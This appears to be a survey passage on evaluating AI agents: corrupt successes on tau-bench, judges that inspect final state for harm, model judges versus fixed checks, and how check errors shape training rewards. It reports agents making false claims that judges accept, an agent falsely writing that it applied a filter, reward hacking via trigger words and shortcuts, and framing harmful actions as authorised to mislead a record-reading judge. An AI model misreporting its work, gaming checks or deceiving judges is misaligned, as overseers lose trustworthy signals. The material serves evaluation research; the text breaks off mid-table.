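Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged as corrupt successes. They confirmed 124 of them (95%) and attributed the other seven to mistakes by the judge or to the way the simulation ended. This is good evidence that most flagged runs contain some violation, but it doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed, because they didn't review every run it had cleared. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, so its 27% would be too low if it tended to overlook its own mistakes. For the retail tasks, a smaller spot check of the judge's findings confirmed 134 of 150.

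The confirmed cases also vary widely in seriousness. In one, a customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209. In another, the agent correctly told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified but left out an exception for cabin upgrades. Some violations weren't the agent's fault. One customer confirmed a new booking, and the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the booking. The run passed the official check only because of this interruption. The check's reference database contained no new booking, so the agent would have failed if it had made the one it promised.

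#### Why another airline test found few violations

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) reports a much lower rate of violations. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor, 95 to 99% of successful runs broke none of the rules that Yu had encoded. Differences in what counts as a violation probably explain much of the gap. Yu's code checks whether the agent's calls to change data follow 16 written rules, so it would not flag a wrong departure time or a false note about membership.

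Cao and colleagues found 178 violations in their 131 airline cases of corrupt success. Of these violations, 95 are untrue statements about the rules or the data, and only 50 concern policy compliance, the category closest to Yu's. If τ-bench's 50 airline tasks with four attempts each gave about 296 successful runs across the three models, then 44% of the successes were corrupt, but only 17% involved a policy-compliance violation. That share ranged from 11% for GPT-5 to 29% for Mistral. The policy-compliance category is still broader than Yu's, because it includes unauthorised offers and unnecessary transfers to a human.

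The models and the conditions account for some of the remaining difference. In the runs behind Yu's 99%, a program blocked forbidden calls before they took effect, so a low rate of violations is expected. Without this program, 17 of 98 passing runs by another model broke an encoded rule. That is also 17%, but the methods are so different that the exact match is a coincidence.

The official check already fails many runs that break rules. A forbidden cancellation usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run fails and is not counted as a corrupt success. But a run with a misleading statement usually passes, because the database still ends up correct. Passing runs can therefore have a low rate of forbidden writes and a high rate of false statements.

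A code-based judge misses violations of any rule that nobody encoded, while a language model judge can flag a harmless difference in wording, as GPT-5 did when an agent wrote "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable". These false alarms made up only about 5% of the reviewed cases, too few to explain the gap.

### A judge that inspects what the agent left behind

Benchmarks also use fixed checks to detect harm directly. In *SAFEARENA*, Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) gave web agents 250 harmful requests, such as posting misinformation on a forum, and scored them with checks like WebArena's. A pass means the agent did the harmful task. GPT-4o passed on 22.8% of the harmful tasks and 34.4% of a matching set of harmless ones. Tur and colleagues acknowledge that a fail isn't evidence of safety. For example, the check may miss an agent that posts a variant of the message on a different site.

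A language model could look for the harm wherever it ended up. In November 2026, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested this idea under three conditions, with the same judge model and the same definition of harm in each:

- The *record judge* reads the user's instruction, the agent's actions and its final message.
- The *state judge* sees none of the agent's actions or messages. It has read-only tools with which it can inspect the files, settings and pages that the agent left behind.
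- The *combined judge* has both the record and the tools.

The table gives the number of harmful runs that each judge caught in three sets of runs. Two sets came from DecodingTrust, a collection of tasks that provoke agents into causing harm. Agents had access to a file system in one set and a browser in the other. The third set, OS-Harm, contains desktop runs that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. The "either" column counts runs caught by the record judge, the state judge or both.

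| Test set | Harmful runs | Record judge | State judge | Either | Combined judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 30 (68%) | 39 (89%) | 41 (93%) | 40 (91%) |
| Browser | 22 | 5 (23%) | 21 (95%) | 21 (95%) | 20 (91%) |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 41 (67%) | 39 (64%) | 47 (77%) | 42 (69%) |

These are detection rates among harmful runs. They don't measure how often runs that pass a goal check cause harm, because in many of the tasks the agent was instructed to cause the harm.

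The state judge did far better on the file-system and browser runs, but not on OS-Harm. Part of the reason may be how researchers labelled runs as harmful. In the DecodingTrust sets, a separate program inspected the final state, while in OS-Harm, people read the record. Each method favours the judge that sees the same evidence as the labeller. Some of the state judge's apparent false alarms on OS-Harm could be real harms that the labellers had no way to see.

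False alarms were still a problem. Of 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the record judge wrongly flagged 6 as harmful and the state judge flagged 14. Counting a run as harmful if either judge flagged it produced 15 false alarms. The state judge also gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 browser runs, none of them harmful.

#### Why two separate judges did better than one

The combined judge caught fewer harmful runs than the two separate judges together on all three sets, even though it had all the evidence. It caught one fewer on each of the DecodingTrust sets and five fewer on OS-Harm. The difference in the judge's behaviour was clearer than the difference in its accuracy. On the OS-Harm runs, the state judge made an average of 18.5 calls to gather evidence, while the combined judge made 7.4, although both had the same budget. The combined judge apparently gathered less evidence because it already had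 an account of what had happened.

The record can also mislead a judge because the user and the agent wrote much of it. In a small experiment, Setia and colleagues kept the harmful action and its result the same but changed the surrounding wording. When the agent had to confirm that it had complied with its instructions, the record judge caught 4 of 6 harmful runs. When the instructions also presented the action as authorised, it caught 1 of 6. The state judge caught all 6 both times. The drop from 4 to 1 could easily be chance, but presenting a harmful action as authorised is an obvious way someone might deceive a judge that reads only the record.

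Judging only the state also misses some harmful runs. In eight of the ten harmful runs that only the record judge caught, the agent followed a harmful instruction but left the state unchanged. The two judges together missed 18 of the 127 harmful runs. In one, a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) had not yet produced any output when the state judge checked. In another, the agent had deleted documents, and the judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A snapshot from before the run would have solved the second problem but not the first.

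#### From discoveries to fixed checks

Setia and colleagues suggest running the state judge once over a wide range of attempts and comparing its verdicts with those of the benchmark's own checks. Where the judge flags harm and a check doesn't, the run may reveal a route to the harm that the check's author didn't foresee. The author can then write a cheap, repeatable check for that route. They don't propose using the judge to score every run, because it is slow, its verdicts may vary, and with GPT-4.1 it cost about $0.51 per run.

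On the DecodingTrust file-system tasks, the benchmark's own checks caught 7 of 8 harmful runs in which the agent followed the expected route. In the other 36 harmful runs, Setia and colleagues had changed details such as the destination folder, the file name or the encoding. The checks caught only 1 of these, while the state judge caught 32. Setia and colleagues chose the changes to get around the checks, so these figures don't mean that the checks miss most harm in ordinary use.

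Suppose a check looks for a stolen customer list in one particular folder, and the state judge finds the list in another. The author could add the second folder to the check, but the next agent might use a third. A better check would search the whole disk for the list's contents, whatever the file's name. It would still miss an encrypted copy, so the author might need to revise the check again as agents find new methods. Someone also has to confirm each finding before turning it into a check, because a false alarm written into code would recur in every similar run.

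## Language-model judges compared with fixed checks

A fixed check requires knowing in advance what success will look like. This is often impossible on live websites, because prices and headlines change from day to day and many requests have more than one good answer. In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) could write a stable reference answer for only 22.3% of the 643 tasks in their benchmark. To score runs automatically, they instead had a language model judge whether each one had succeeded.

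A model judge receives the user's request and part of the record of the run, such as screenshots, the list of actions or the agent's final message. It returns a written explanation and a verdict. Nobody has to write a check for the task, but the verdict depends on which evidence the judge sees and how strictly it reads the request.

### From one prompt to a series of stages

WebVoyager's judge makes a single call to a model. The model receives the request, the agent's final answer and either the last few screenshots or all of them, but not the list of actions. If the answer conflicts with a screenshot, the model must go with the screenshot. If the answer includes something that isn't in any screenshot, the model must accept the answer. This second rule makes sense when the judge receives only a few screenshots, since the agent may have read the fact on an earlier page. But it also allows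 an agent to pass with an invented price if the price isn't shown in the screenshots the judge receives.

In He and colleagues' test on 300 runs, the judge agreed with people 75.3% of the time when given only the last screenshot and 85.3% when given all of them. The higher figure corresponds to a kappa of 0.70, about the same as the agreement among the human reviewers. They also used three models as both agents and judges, and each model gave the highest success rate to its own agent. Claude 3 Opus scored its own agent at 61.6%, while GPT-4V scored the same agent at 52.8%. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still uses this judge design, with the last 15 screenshots and GPT-4o in place of the discontinued GPT-4V.

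Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found two weaknesses in it. Agents often made false claims in their final answers, and the judge accepted them. Long runs also produced too many screenshots for the model to use well, and runs by OpenAI's Operator agent often had more than 100. Xue and colleagues' own judge, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. The model lists the key points of the request, such as a location and a minimum rating.
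2. It describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. Screenshots that score 3 or more go on to the last step.
3. It reads the request, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions, and decides whether the run succeeded.

WebJudge's input doesn't include the agent's final answer, so a false claim there can't affect its verdict. But when a task requires an answer, an agent that opens the right page and then reports the wrong figure can pass. Xue and colleagues tested the judge on Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs by six agents. WebVoyager's judge, using the same model, matched them on 78.7% of runs by the five agents that give a final answer.

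### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft built a judge called the Universal Verifier, which reads the agent's final answer, actions and screenshots, and checks for false statements in several stages. In one of their examples, the user asks for the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights from Singapore to Langkawi and back, or a note that no flights are available on the requested dates.

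The model first writes criteria from the request alone. For the flight task, the criteria are to run the search (2 points), find out whether there are direct flights both ways (7 points) and, if there are, report the seat price (4 points). Early versions wrote and scored the criteria in one call, and the model tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had done. Early versions also included requirements the user hadn't stated. When a user wanted a concert and some songs by its performers, one early version deducted points for missing ticket prices and web links, and failed a run that the later version passes.

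The model then scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant ones per criterion, so dozens of screenshots of the search don't displace the one that shows the seat price. The model scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's actions and text and then with the screenshots, which take precedence over anything the agent said. A difference between the two scores can reveal a false statement. In one run, the agent reported that a piece of software had improved an image-captioning score by 6.2%, when the page it had opened showed 2.8%.

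The result is a process score, which counts only the criteria that apply:

process score = points earned / points available

The agent in the flight example earned 2, 7 and 1 points, so its score was 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the criterion about the seat price would not have counted, and an agent that reported the lack of direct flights could have scored 9/9.

Next, the model checks for side effects, which criteria written beforehand can't fully cover. One user only wanted to compare shipping options for a car part, but the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. A side effect lowers the process score and nearly always makes the outcome a failure.

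The outcome verdict is a separate yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It differs from the process score mainly when something outside the agent's control stops it from finishing. For example, an agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page gets full marks for process but fails on outcome, because the user doesn't have the product.

### The 70% limit on precision in 2025

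A year before the Universal Verifier, Lù and colleagues tested 12 model judges on AgentRewardBench's expert-labelled runs, and none reached 70% precision. The most precise judge used GPT-4o and was given the agent's actions and reasoning, along with a text outline of the final page. The table compares it with the benchmarks' official checks on the same 1,106 runs. The judge's counts are calculated from its precision and recall.

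| | Official checks | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 83.8% | 69.8% |
| Recall | 55.9% | 83.1% |
| False passes | 32 | 106 |
| False fails | 130 | 50 |
| Reported success rate (reviewers: 26.7%) | 17.8% | 31.7% |

The judge and the checks made almost the same number of errors, 156 and 162, but mostly in opposite directions. The judge passed 13% of the failed runs, compared with 4% for the checks, while missing far fewer successes. The checks are better for collecting successful runs as training examples, because fewer of their passes are false. The judge might be better for finding out which tasks an agent can do at all.

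Many of the judges' false passes occurred because the judge accepted the agent's own account of what it had done. In one office task, the user asked for a search filter on a particular ID. The agent failed several times, then wrote in its reasoning that it had applied the filter. The judge repeated this claim in its explanation and passed the run, although no filter was in place. A fixed check that read the list's filter settings would have failed the run.

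Xue and colleagues later tested WebJudge on the same runs. With o4-mini, its precision was 82.0%, well above the earlier limit and close to that of the official checks. But it also became almost as strict as the checks. Based on its published precision and success rates for WebArena, it passed 85 of the 310 runs, of which about 69 were real successes. Its recall there was therefore about 58%, compared with 54% for the official checks, so it lost most of the recall advantage that model judges usually have.

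### The April 2026 results

Rosset and colleagues compared the three designs on CUAVerifierBench, their collection of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on the WebTailBench benchmark, and outside reviewers managed by the browser company Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. The false-fail rate in the table is the share of successful runs that the judge rejected, or 100% minus recall.

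| Judge | Model | False-pass rate, 140 runs | False-fail rate, 140 runs | False-pass rate, 106 runs | False-fail rate, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

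The Universal Verifier rarely passed a failed run, but it rejected almost a third of the successes.

WebVoyager's judge agreed with the labels on only 67% of the 140 runs, compared with 85.3% in WebVoyager's own 2024 test, even though a similar share of the runs were successes. A likely reason is that Fara-7B makes many false claims (about one per run on WebTailBench, by the Universal Verifier's count), and the judge is instructed to believe claims that the screenshots neither confirm nor contradict.

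#### Why a newer model rejected more successes

Putting GPT-5.2 into the older designs cut false passes sharply but raised false fails in every case. The newer model seems stricter as well as more accurate. Rosset and colleagues tested this more directly by changing only the model that scored the Universal Verifier's criteria. GPT-4o passed 34% of failed runs and rejected 14% of successful runs, while GPT-5.2 passed no failed runs and rejected 28% of successful ones.

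A strict judge rejects some successful runs because a long run nearly always contains some small fault, such as a rounded price or a reasonable inference that no screenshot confirms. A more capable model probably finds more of these faults, and the older prompts offer little guidance on which ones matter. WebJudge's instructions for Online-Mind2Web even require the judge to fail a run for some of them. For example, a run fails if the user wants something under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, although everything the agent found is within the user's budget. The expert who designed the Universal Verifier addressed the same problem with a rule that separates trivial faults from critical ones. Rosset and colleagues report that general rules of this kind produced large gains in agreement with people.

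They conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design rather than its model. The 140 runs support this, because the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds than either older design when all three used the same model. The 106 runs support it less clearly, because the Universal Verifier passed far fewer failed runs than WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 but rejected 31% of successful runs, compared with 18% for WebVoyager's judge.

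### Testing the results

Rosset and colleagues measured the 1% false-pass rate on the runs they used to develop the Universal Verifier. Their expert revised the system over 32 experiments in three weeks and measured each version against the same 140 runs. The in-house reviewers followed the same guidelines for success as the verifier. The 1% rate therefore reflects how well the system can fit one set of labels, and the rate on new runs is probably higher.

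The sample is also small. The published rates imply that only 59 of the 140 runs were failures. If the true false-pass rate were 5%, the verifier would still have about a 5% chance of passing none of those failures.

#### Reviewers who had seen the verdict

The 106 runs are a better test, but the output of the verifier being tested could have influenced their labels. Two reviewers first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, then saw its verdict and scores and could change their minds. According to an appendix caption, the headline comparison uses the "UV-informed" labels, which the reviewers gave after seeing the verdict.

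Rosset and colleagues also published the verifier's agreement with the reviewers at each stage. The number of successes and the number the verifier passed can be calculated from the published rates.

| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reviewers labelled as successes | 29 | 17 |
| Successes that the verifier passed | 11 | 11 |
| False-fail rate | 62% | 35% |
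| False-pass rate | 5% | 4% |
| Kappa, verifier and reviewers | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Kappa, one reviewer and the other | 0.57 | 0.53 |

(The headline 8% and 31% are averages over three repetitions of the verifier, so they differ slightly from the last column.)

The low false-pass rate hardly depends on the choice of labels, but the false-fail rate does. Against the independent labels, the verifier rejected 62% of the successful runs. This rate fell to 35% because the reviewers relabelled a net 12 runs as failures, not because the verifier found more successes.

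The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other also depends on which labels are used. The verifier does slightly better than that with the informed labels, but with the independent ones its kappa is 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the two reviewers. Even this comparison may favour the verifier, since the reviewers saw its criteria from the start.

Some of the changes were clearly corrections. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. A reviewer accepted the run, then saw from the verifier's explanation that a cheaper car was still visible in the results. But people also tend to defer to a detailed explanation. Of the 34 individual judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure after the verifier had marked the run as a failure. Researchers could separate correction from deference by showing some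 reviewers a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict and counting how many change their minds.

The informed labels probably make the older judges look somewhat worse than they are, but not enough to change the main comparison. Even if WebVoyager's judge had passed all 12 relabelled runs, its false-pass rate on the independent labels would still be about 53%.

Browserbase's announcement claims more than the results support. It puts the false-pass rate at "essentially 0%" and says that if the verifier reports a success, the agent really did succeed. In the table, the reviewers labelled four of the verifier's 15 passes as failures, both before and after seeing its verdict. Its precision was only about 73%, which is low because most of this agent's runs were failures.

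#### One judge as the reference for another

Rosset and colleagues also used the Universal Verifier as the reference for evaluating other benchmarks' judges. Against that reference, Online-Mind2Web's judge had a false-pass rate of 23% on runs by Fara-7B and 49% on runs by an agent built on GPT-5. The judge seems much easier for the stronger agent to satisfy.

However, the Universal Verifier's own errors could produce much of the gap. When it wrongly rejects a successful run, a judge that correctly passes that run is counted as making a false pass. If the verifier rejects 31% of real successes and passes 8% of real failures for both agents, its pass rates of 15.8% for Fara-7B and 48.6% for the GPT-5 agent would imply true success rates of about 13% and 67%. A perfect judge would then appear to have a false-pass rate of 5% for Fara-7B and 40% for the GPT-5 agent.

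The verifier's error rates for the GPT-5 agent are unknown, so this calculation can't replace the published figures. But the 49% isn't a reliable measure of the share of the agent's real failures that the judge passed.

### Judges that see more than screenshots

A judge can't confirm from screenshots alone that an application saved a change or that a filter took effect. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its judge, NavEval, the network requests that the agent's browser sent. WebArena Verified's fixed code uses network requests in much the same way. When all three judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5, NavEval agreed with people on 91.2% of runs, WebJudge on 81.0% and WebVoyager's judge on 77.1%.

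The last two figures are less impressive than they look, because people accepted only about 22 to 30% of these agents' runs, depending on the type of task. A judge that rejected every run would therefore agree with people 70 to 78% of the time. NavEval's result is well above that level, but its developers also designed the benchmark. The benchmark's navigation tasks depend heavily on precise queries and filters, and network requests are especially good evidence of whether an agent got these right.

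#### VeriCUA

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) lets the judge inspect the application after the agent has finished. The judge first explores the application to decide what to check. If the task was to save a note, for example, it finds out where the application keeps notes and how its database is organised. It then writes requirements from the user's request and looks for evidence on each one, using screenshots, file reads, database queries or short checks that it writes itself. All of its tools are read-only.

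VeriCUA uses fixed rules to turn its findings into a verdict. A requirement counts as met if at least one piece of stored evidence confirms it, and as unmet if two separate checks refute it. The agent's claim to have finished can guide the search for evidence, but it can't satisfy a requirement by itself. If the evidence doesn't settle a requirement and none of the others has failed, VeriCUA abstains. In one phone task, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three and reported success. A screenshot judge and an automatically written script both passed the run, but VeriCUA failed it after finding the extra recordings in the phone's media store.

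Sun and colleagues tested the system on phone tasks from AndroidWorld, desktop tasks from OSWorld and scientific software tasks from a benchmark called ScienceBoard:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | False-pass rate | Abstained | Accuracy when it decided | False-pass rate of generated scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 90.5% | 7.7% | 18% | 95.1% | 16.9% |
| OSWorld | 79.5% | 13.9% | 22% | 88.7% | 25.9% |
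| ScienceBoard | 86.4% | 5.4% | 30% | 91.6% | 21.7% |

The same model wrote the generated scripts without first inspecting the application. These scripts often checked the wrong place, particularly in the scientific software.

Abstentions count as fails in the accuracy and false-pass figures, which makes a cautious judge look better when most runs are failures. On ScienceBoard, where the agent succeeded in only 23.7% of runs, a judge that rejected everything would be 76.3% accurate. Caution also lowers recall, which was 88% on AndroidWorld but only 60% on ScienceBoard.

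The table compares VeriCUA's verdicts with those of each benchmark's official check, not with human labels. Every disagreement counts as a VeriCUA error, so the results can't show that it is better than the checks. On OSWorld, Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false passes to errors in the official check. If they are right, the real false-pass rate on OSWorld is about 5%. They also had a model from a different family review 81 runs on which VeriCUA and the official label disagreed, and it agreed with VeriCUA on 51. This makes VeriCUA useful for finding suspect checks, although people would have to confirm the errors.

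Access to stored data had the largest effect on how often VeriCUA reached a verdict. On AndroidWorld, it abstained on 55% of runs when it could inspect only the screen, and on 18% when it could also read files and databases. The number of false passes was three in both cases.

Without that access, VeriCUA's advantage was much smaller. On 715 recorded WebArena runs, where it could read only the recording, its accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 81.3% for the best of three simpler judges. For the 23% of these runs where the evidence was inconclusive, VeriCUA used an ordinary one-pass verdict instead.

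Sun and colleagues also tested VeriCUA on 1,019 human-labelled recordings from phones, desktops and the web. It was right on 87.2% of them, and a single call to the same Gemini model was right on 87.0%. On the 284 hardest recordings, VeriCUA was right on 70.4% and the single call on 57.0%, but a single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 69.7%. Using a stronger model may therefore improve accuracy on recordings about as much as using a more elaborate procedure.

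### The cost of a verdict

A fixed check costs almost nothing to run, while the cost of model judges varies widely. The table's figures for judges built from separate model calls are calculated for a run with 47 screenshots, which Rosset and colleagues describe as typical.

| Method | Work per verdict |
|---|---|
| Fixed check | A short program and no model calls, unless it compares answers with a model |
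| WebVoyager's judge | 1 model call, with many screenshots |
| WebJudge | 49 model calls, one per screenshot and two more |
| Universal Verifier | 65 model calls, most of them in parallel |
| Generated script on AndroidWorld | 16,200 tokens and about 60 seconds |
| VeriCUA on AndroidWorld | 39,200 tokens and about 97 seconds |
| VeriCUA on recorded WebArena runs | 150,000 to 208,000 tokens |

(A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which companies charge for the use of a model.)

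The number of calls is only a rough guide to price, because a call with one screenshot costs much less than a call with 47. Xue and colleagues also trained a small model to choose the screenshots for WebJudge, so it needs only two calls to a large model, no matter how long the run is. This version agreed with people on 87.0% of the Online-Mind2Web runs, slightly more often than the original.

Three simple judges together used 43,000 to 61,000 tokens on a recorded WebArena run, about a third of what VeriCUA used. Sun and colleagues consider VeriCUA better suited to filtering runs than to interactive use.

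Human review takes longer, and careful studies use at least two people per run. If each reviewer took the 110 seconds that students needed for an average WebArena task, two reviewers at $20 an hour would cost about $1.20 per run. Long runs probably cost more, since a reviewer may have to look through 100 screenshots. The judge that Setia and colleagues used to look for harm cost about $0.51 per run.

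The main expense of a fixed check is the time it takes to write and test it, which running costs leave out. If that takes an hour at $50, and a judge's model calls cost $0.51 per verdict, the check becomes cheaper after about 100 runs of the task. A benchmark that many teams use will reach 100 runs per task quickly, but someone who scores thousands of different tasks a few times each will not. The check also needs repairs whenever the site changes, which adds to its cost.

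A researcher could also combine the two methods by accepting the fixed checks' passes and sending only the failed runs to a judge, since most of the checks' errors are false fails. On AgentRewardBench, the judge would then evaluate 909 runs instead of 1,106. This would recover some of the 130 successes that the checks missed, but the judge's false passes would add to the checks' 32.

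## What agents learn when a check supplies the reward

Developers also use verdicts to train agents, because a check can sort thousands of attempts into good and bad without anyone watching them. An error in the check then changes both how the next version of the agent behaves and how it scores.

### Two ways to train on a verdict

The simpler method is imitation, in which an agent attempts many tasks and developers train a model to reproduce the actions in the runs that passed. False passes add failed runs to the training examples, and false fails discard successful ones. Lù and colleagues therefore compared model judges mainly by precision, and used recall as a secondary measure of how many good examples a judge discards. At the official checks' precision of 83.8%, about one in six training examples would be a failed run.

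Filtering seems to help even when the judge is imperfect. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) compared a model trained on 2,322 runs that a judge had accepted with one trained on all 2,999 runs. The first scored 41.5% on 381 WebArena tasks and the second 37.0%, even though the second had 29% more examples. Chance could explain a gap of that size, but filtering also helped in a larger experiment on phone agents. For *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 15,110 runs and filtered them with their own judge. Training on the accepted runs raised two models' scores on AndroidWorld by 6.9 and 5.0 points, while training on all the runs lowered both scores.

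A judge's overall agreement with a check is a poor guide to how many bad examples the judge lets through. The judge in *Probe to Act* (2026) agreed with the official checks on 83.0% of a sample of VisualWebArena runs. If the checks were right and the agent succeeded in 30 of every 100 runs, the judge's precision could range from 64% (30/47), if all 17 disagreements were false passes, to 100%, if they were all false fails.

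In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from new attempts throughout training. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times. Each run gets a reward r_i, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and an *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes actions more likely if they come from runs with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. If every run in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a large computer-use agent trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards from programs that inspect the state of the environment after each run.

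Reinforcement learning gives an agent many more chances to find a check's weaknesses than imitation does, because the agent keeps trying variations and earns a reward for whatever the check accepts. An agent that learns by imitation can copy only the false passes already in its training data.

### The expected reward

Let p be the probability that a run truly succeeds, t the check's recall and f its false-pass rate. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the expected reward is the probability of a pass, so it follows the same formula as the reported success rate:

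expected reward = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

If the agent's true success rate rises by 10 points, its expected reward rises by 10 × (t − f) points, where t is the check's recall and f is its false-pass rate. With the recall of 0.56 and false-pass rate of 0.04 from AgentRewardBench, that is 5.2 points, about half the increase a perfect check would give. Expected reward rises with the success rate as long as t is greater than f. If the two are equal, the reward carries no information about success, and if f is greater, failures receive more reward on average than successes.

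The derivation assumes that the check's errors do not depend on how the agent behaves. Every successful run must have the same chance t of passing, whatever route the agent took or words it used, and every failed run must have the same chance f of passing.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in training rewards, mostly in mathematics and code. Models often learn despite a great deal of random error. In one study, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, which makes t 0.6 and f 0.4. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the verdicts were correct. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were wrong, although t − f was then 0.4. The formula gives the direction of the average signal, but a particular model may still fail to learn from it. A weaker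 signal can also produce a worse agent if the developers stop training after a fixed number of steps.

A model's test score can rise even when the reward is uninformative. Another study in the review trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on the same test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why, but the Qwen model may have already seen many of the test questions. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so some of the apparent tolerance for errors may be specific to Qwen models.

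### When a shortcut pays better than honest work

Errors in web checks are usually systematic. A check that passes a list of every possible answer will do so every time, and exact match always rejects a correct answer written as a full sentence. An agent can therefore learn to give wrong answers that pass.

Consider some illustrative numbers. An agent that works honestly succeeds in 30% of its runs, and the check's recall is 56%. Honest work then earns the reward in 0.30 × 0.56, or about 17%, of runs. There is also a shortcut that never achieves the goal but passes 20% of the time. The shortcut earns more, so training moves the agent towards it. If recall were 95%, honest work would earn the reward in 28.5% of runs and training would favour it, even though the shortcut works as often as before. (These figures ignore honest failures that pass by mistake. At a false-pass rate of 4% they would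 add about 3 points to each figure for honest work, which changes neither result.)

False fails therefore make false passes more attractive. The next table shows how often a shortcut must pass the check to earn as much reward as honest work, again ignoring honest attempts that miss the goal but still pass.

| True success rate of honest work | Break-even point at 56% recall | Break-even point at 95% recall |
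|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 16.8% | 28.5% |
| 60% | 33.6% | 57.0% |
| 90% | 50.4% | 85.5% |

The risk that an agent learns a shortcut is greatest on hard tasks, where real attempts rarely earn the reward. An agent can also read the task before it acts and use a shortcut only where it works. For example, doing nothing earns the reward on every attempt at some τ-bench airline tasks, so trying to complete those tasks properly can't earn more.

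Training can reinforce a shortcut only after the agent happens to find it, and the result also depends on how much reward the shortcut earns. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers made a check for arithmetic problems accept any answer that contained a trigger word. When the trigger was "python", the model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a clean check. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because correct answers earned more reward.

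False fails also change behaviour directly, though often less harmfully. A model in one study learned to answer in Chinese because the check rejected correct answers in English. A web agent trained with exact match would probably learn to give bare names instead of sentences, which would raise its score without making it better at finding answers.

### Evidence from code, arithmetic and access policies

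Short test suites for computer programs often accept incorrect programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training. Zhang trained a small code model on the same 250 programming tasks under two reward schemes. One used the original suites, with about three tests per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang preregistered the main analyses and ran each version five times, for 400 training steps per run.

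The short suites inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the model trained on them was only 0.20 points behind on new tasks scored by the longer suites. Zhang could rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. In about 48% of the 2,821 false passes, the rewarded program had real bugs.

The model apparently didn't learn to exploit the short suites. False passes made up about the same share of its rewarded programs throughout training. Even before training, it wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Results were broadly similar for two other small models. The study doesn't rule out that a stronger model, or one trained for much longer, would find something to exploit.

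#### Errors that repeat across tasks

A bug that slips past the tests for one program usually doesn't help with the next. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems to find out whether it matters if the same error passes on many tasks. The check accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of possible false passes constant.

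Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when the check accepted each wrong answer on only one problem. When the check accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16%, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. The share ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs in that condition, so a few bad runs heavily affect the average.

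This happens because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. When the check on one problem rejects an answer, the model becomes less likely to give that answer on other problems, and when the check accepts it, the model becomes more likely to. If web agents learn in a similar way, a wrong product code that passes a single task is a minor fault compared with an empty reply that passes every impossible task. Developers should first repair the errors that many tasks share. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

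#### One flawed check and one exact check

In most training experiments, nobody knows the true score of each output. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by using access policies, which are programs that allow or block an action based on features such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain which features had determined a decision. Each policy has only 124,416 possible cases, so the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered. Deliberately flawed checks supplied the reward, while an exact check also scored every output.

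| What the training check rewarded | Score from the training check | True score |
|---|---|---|
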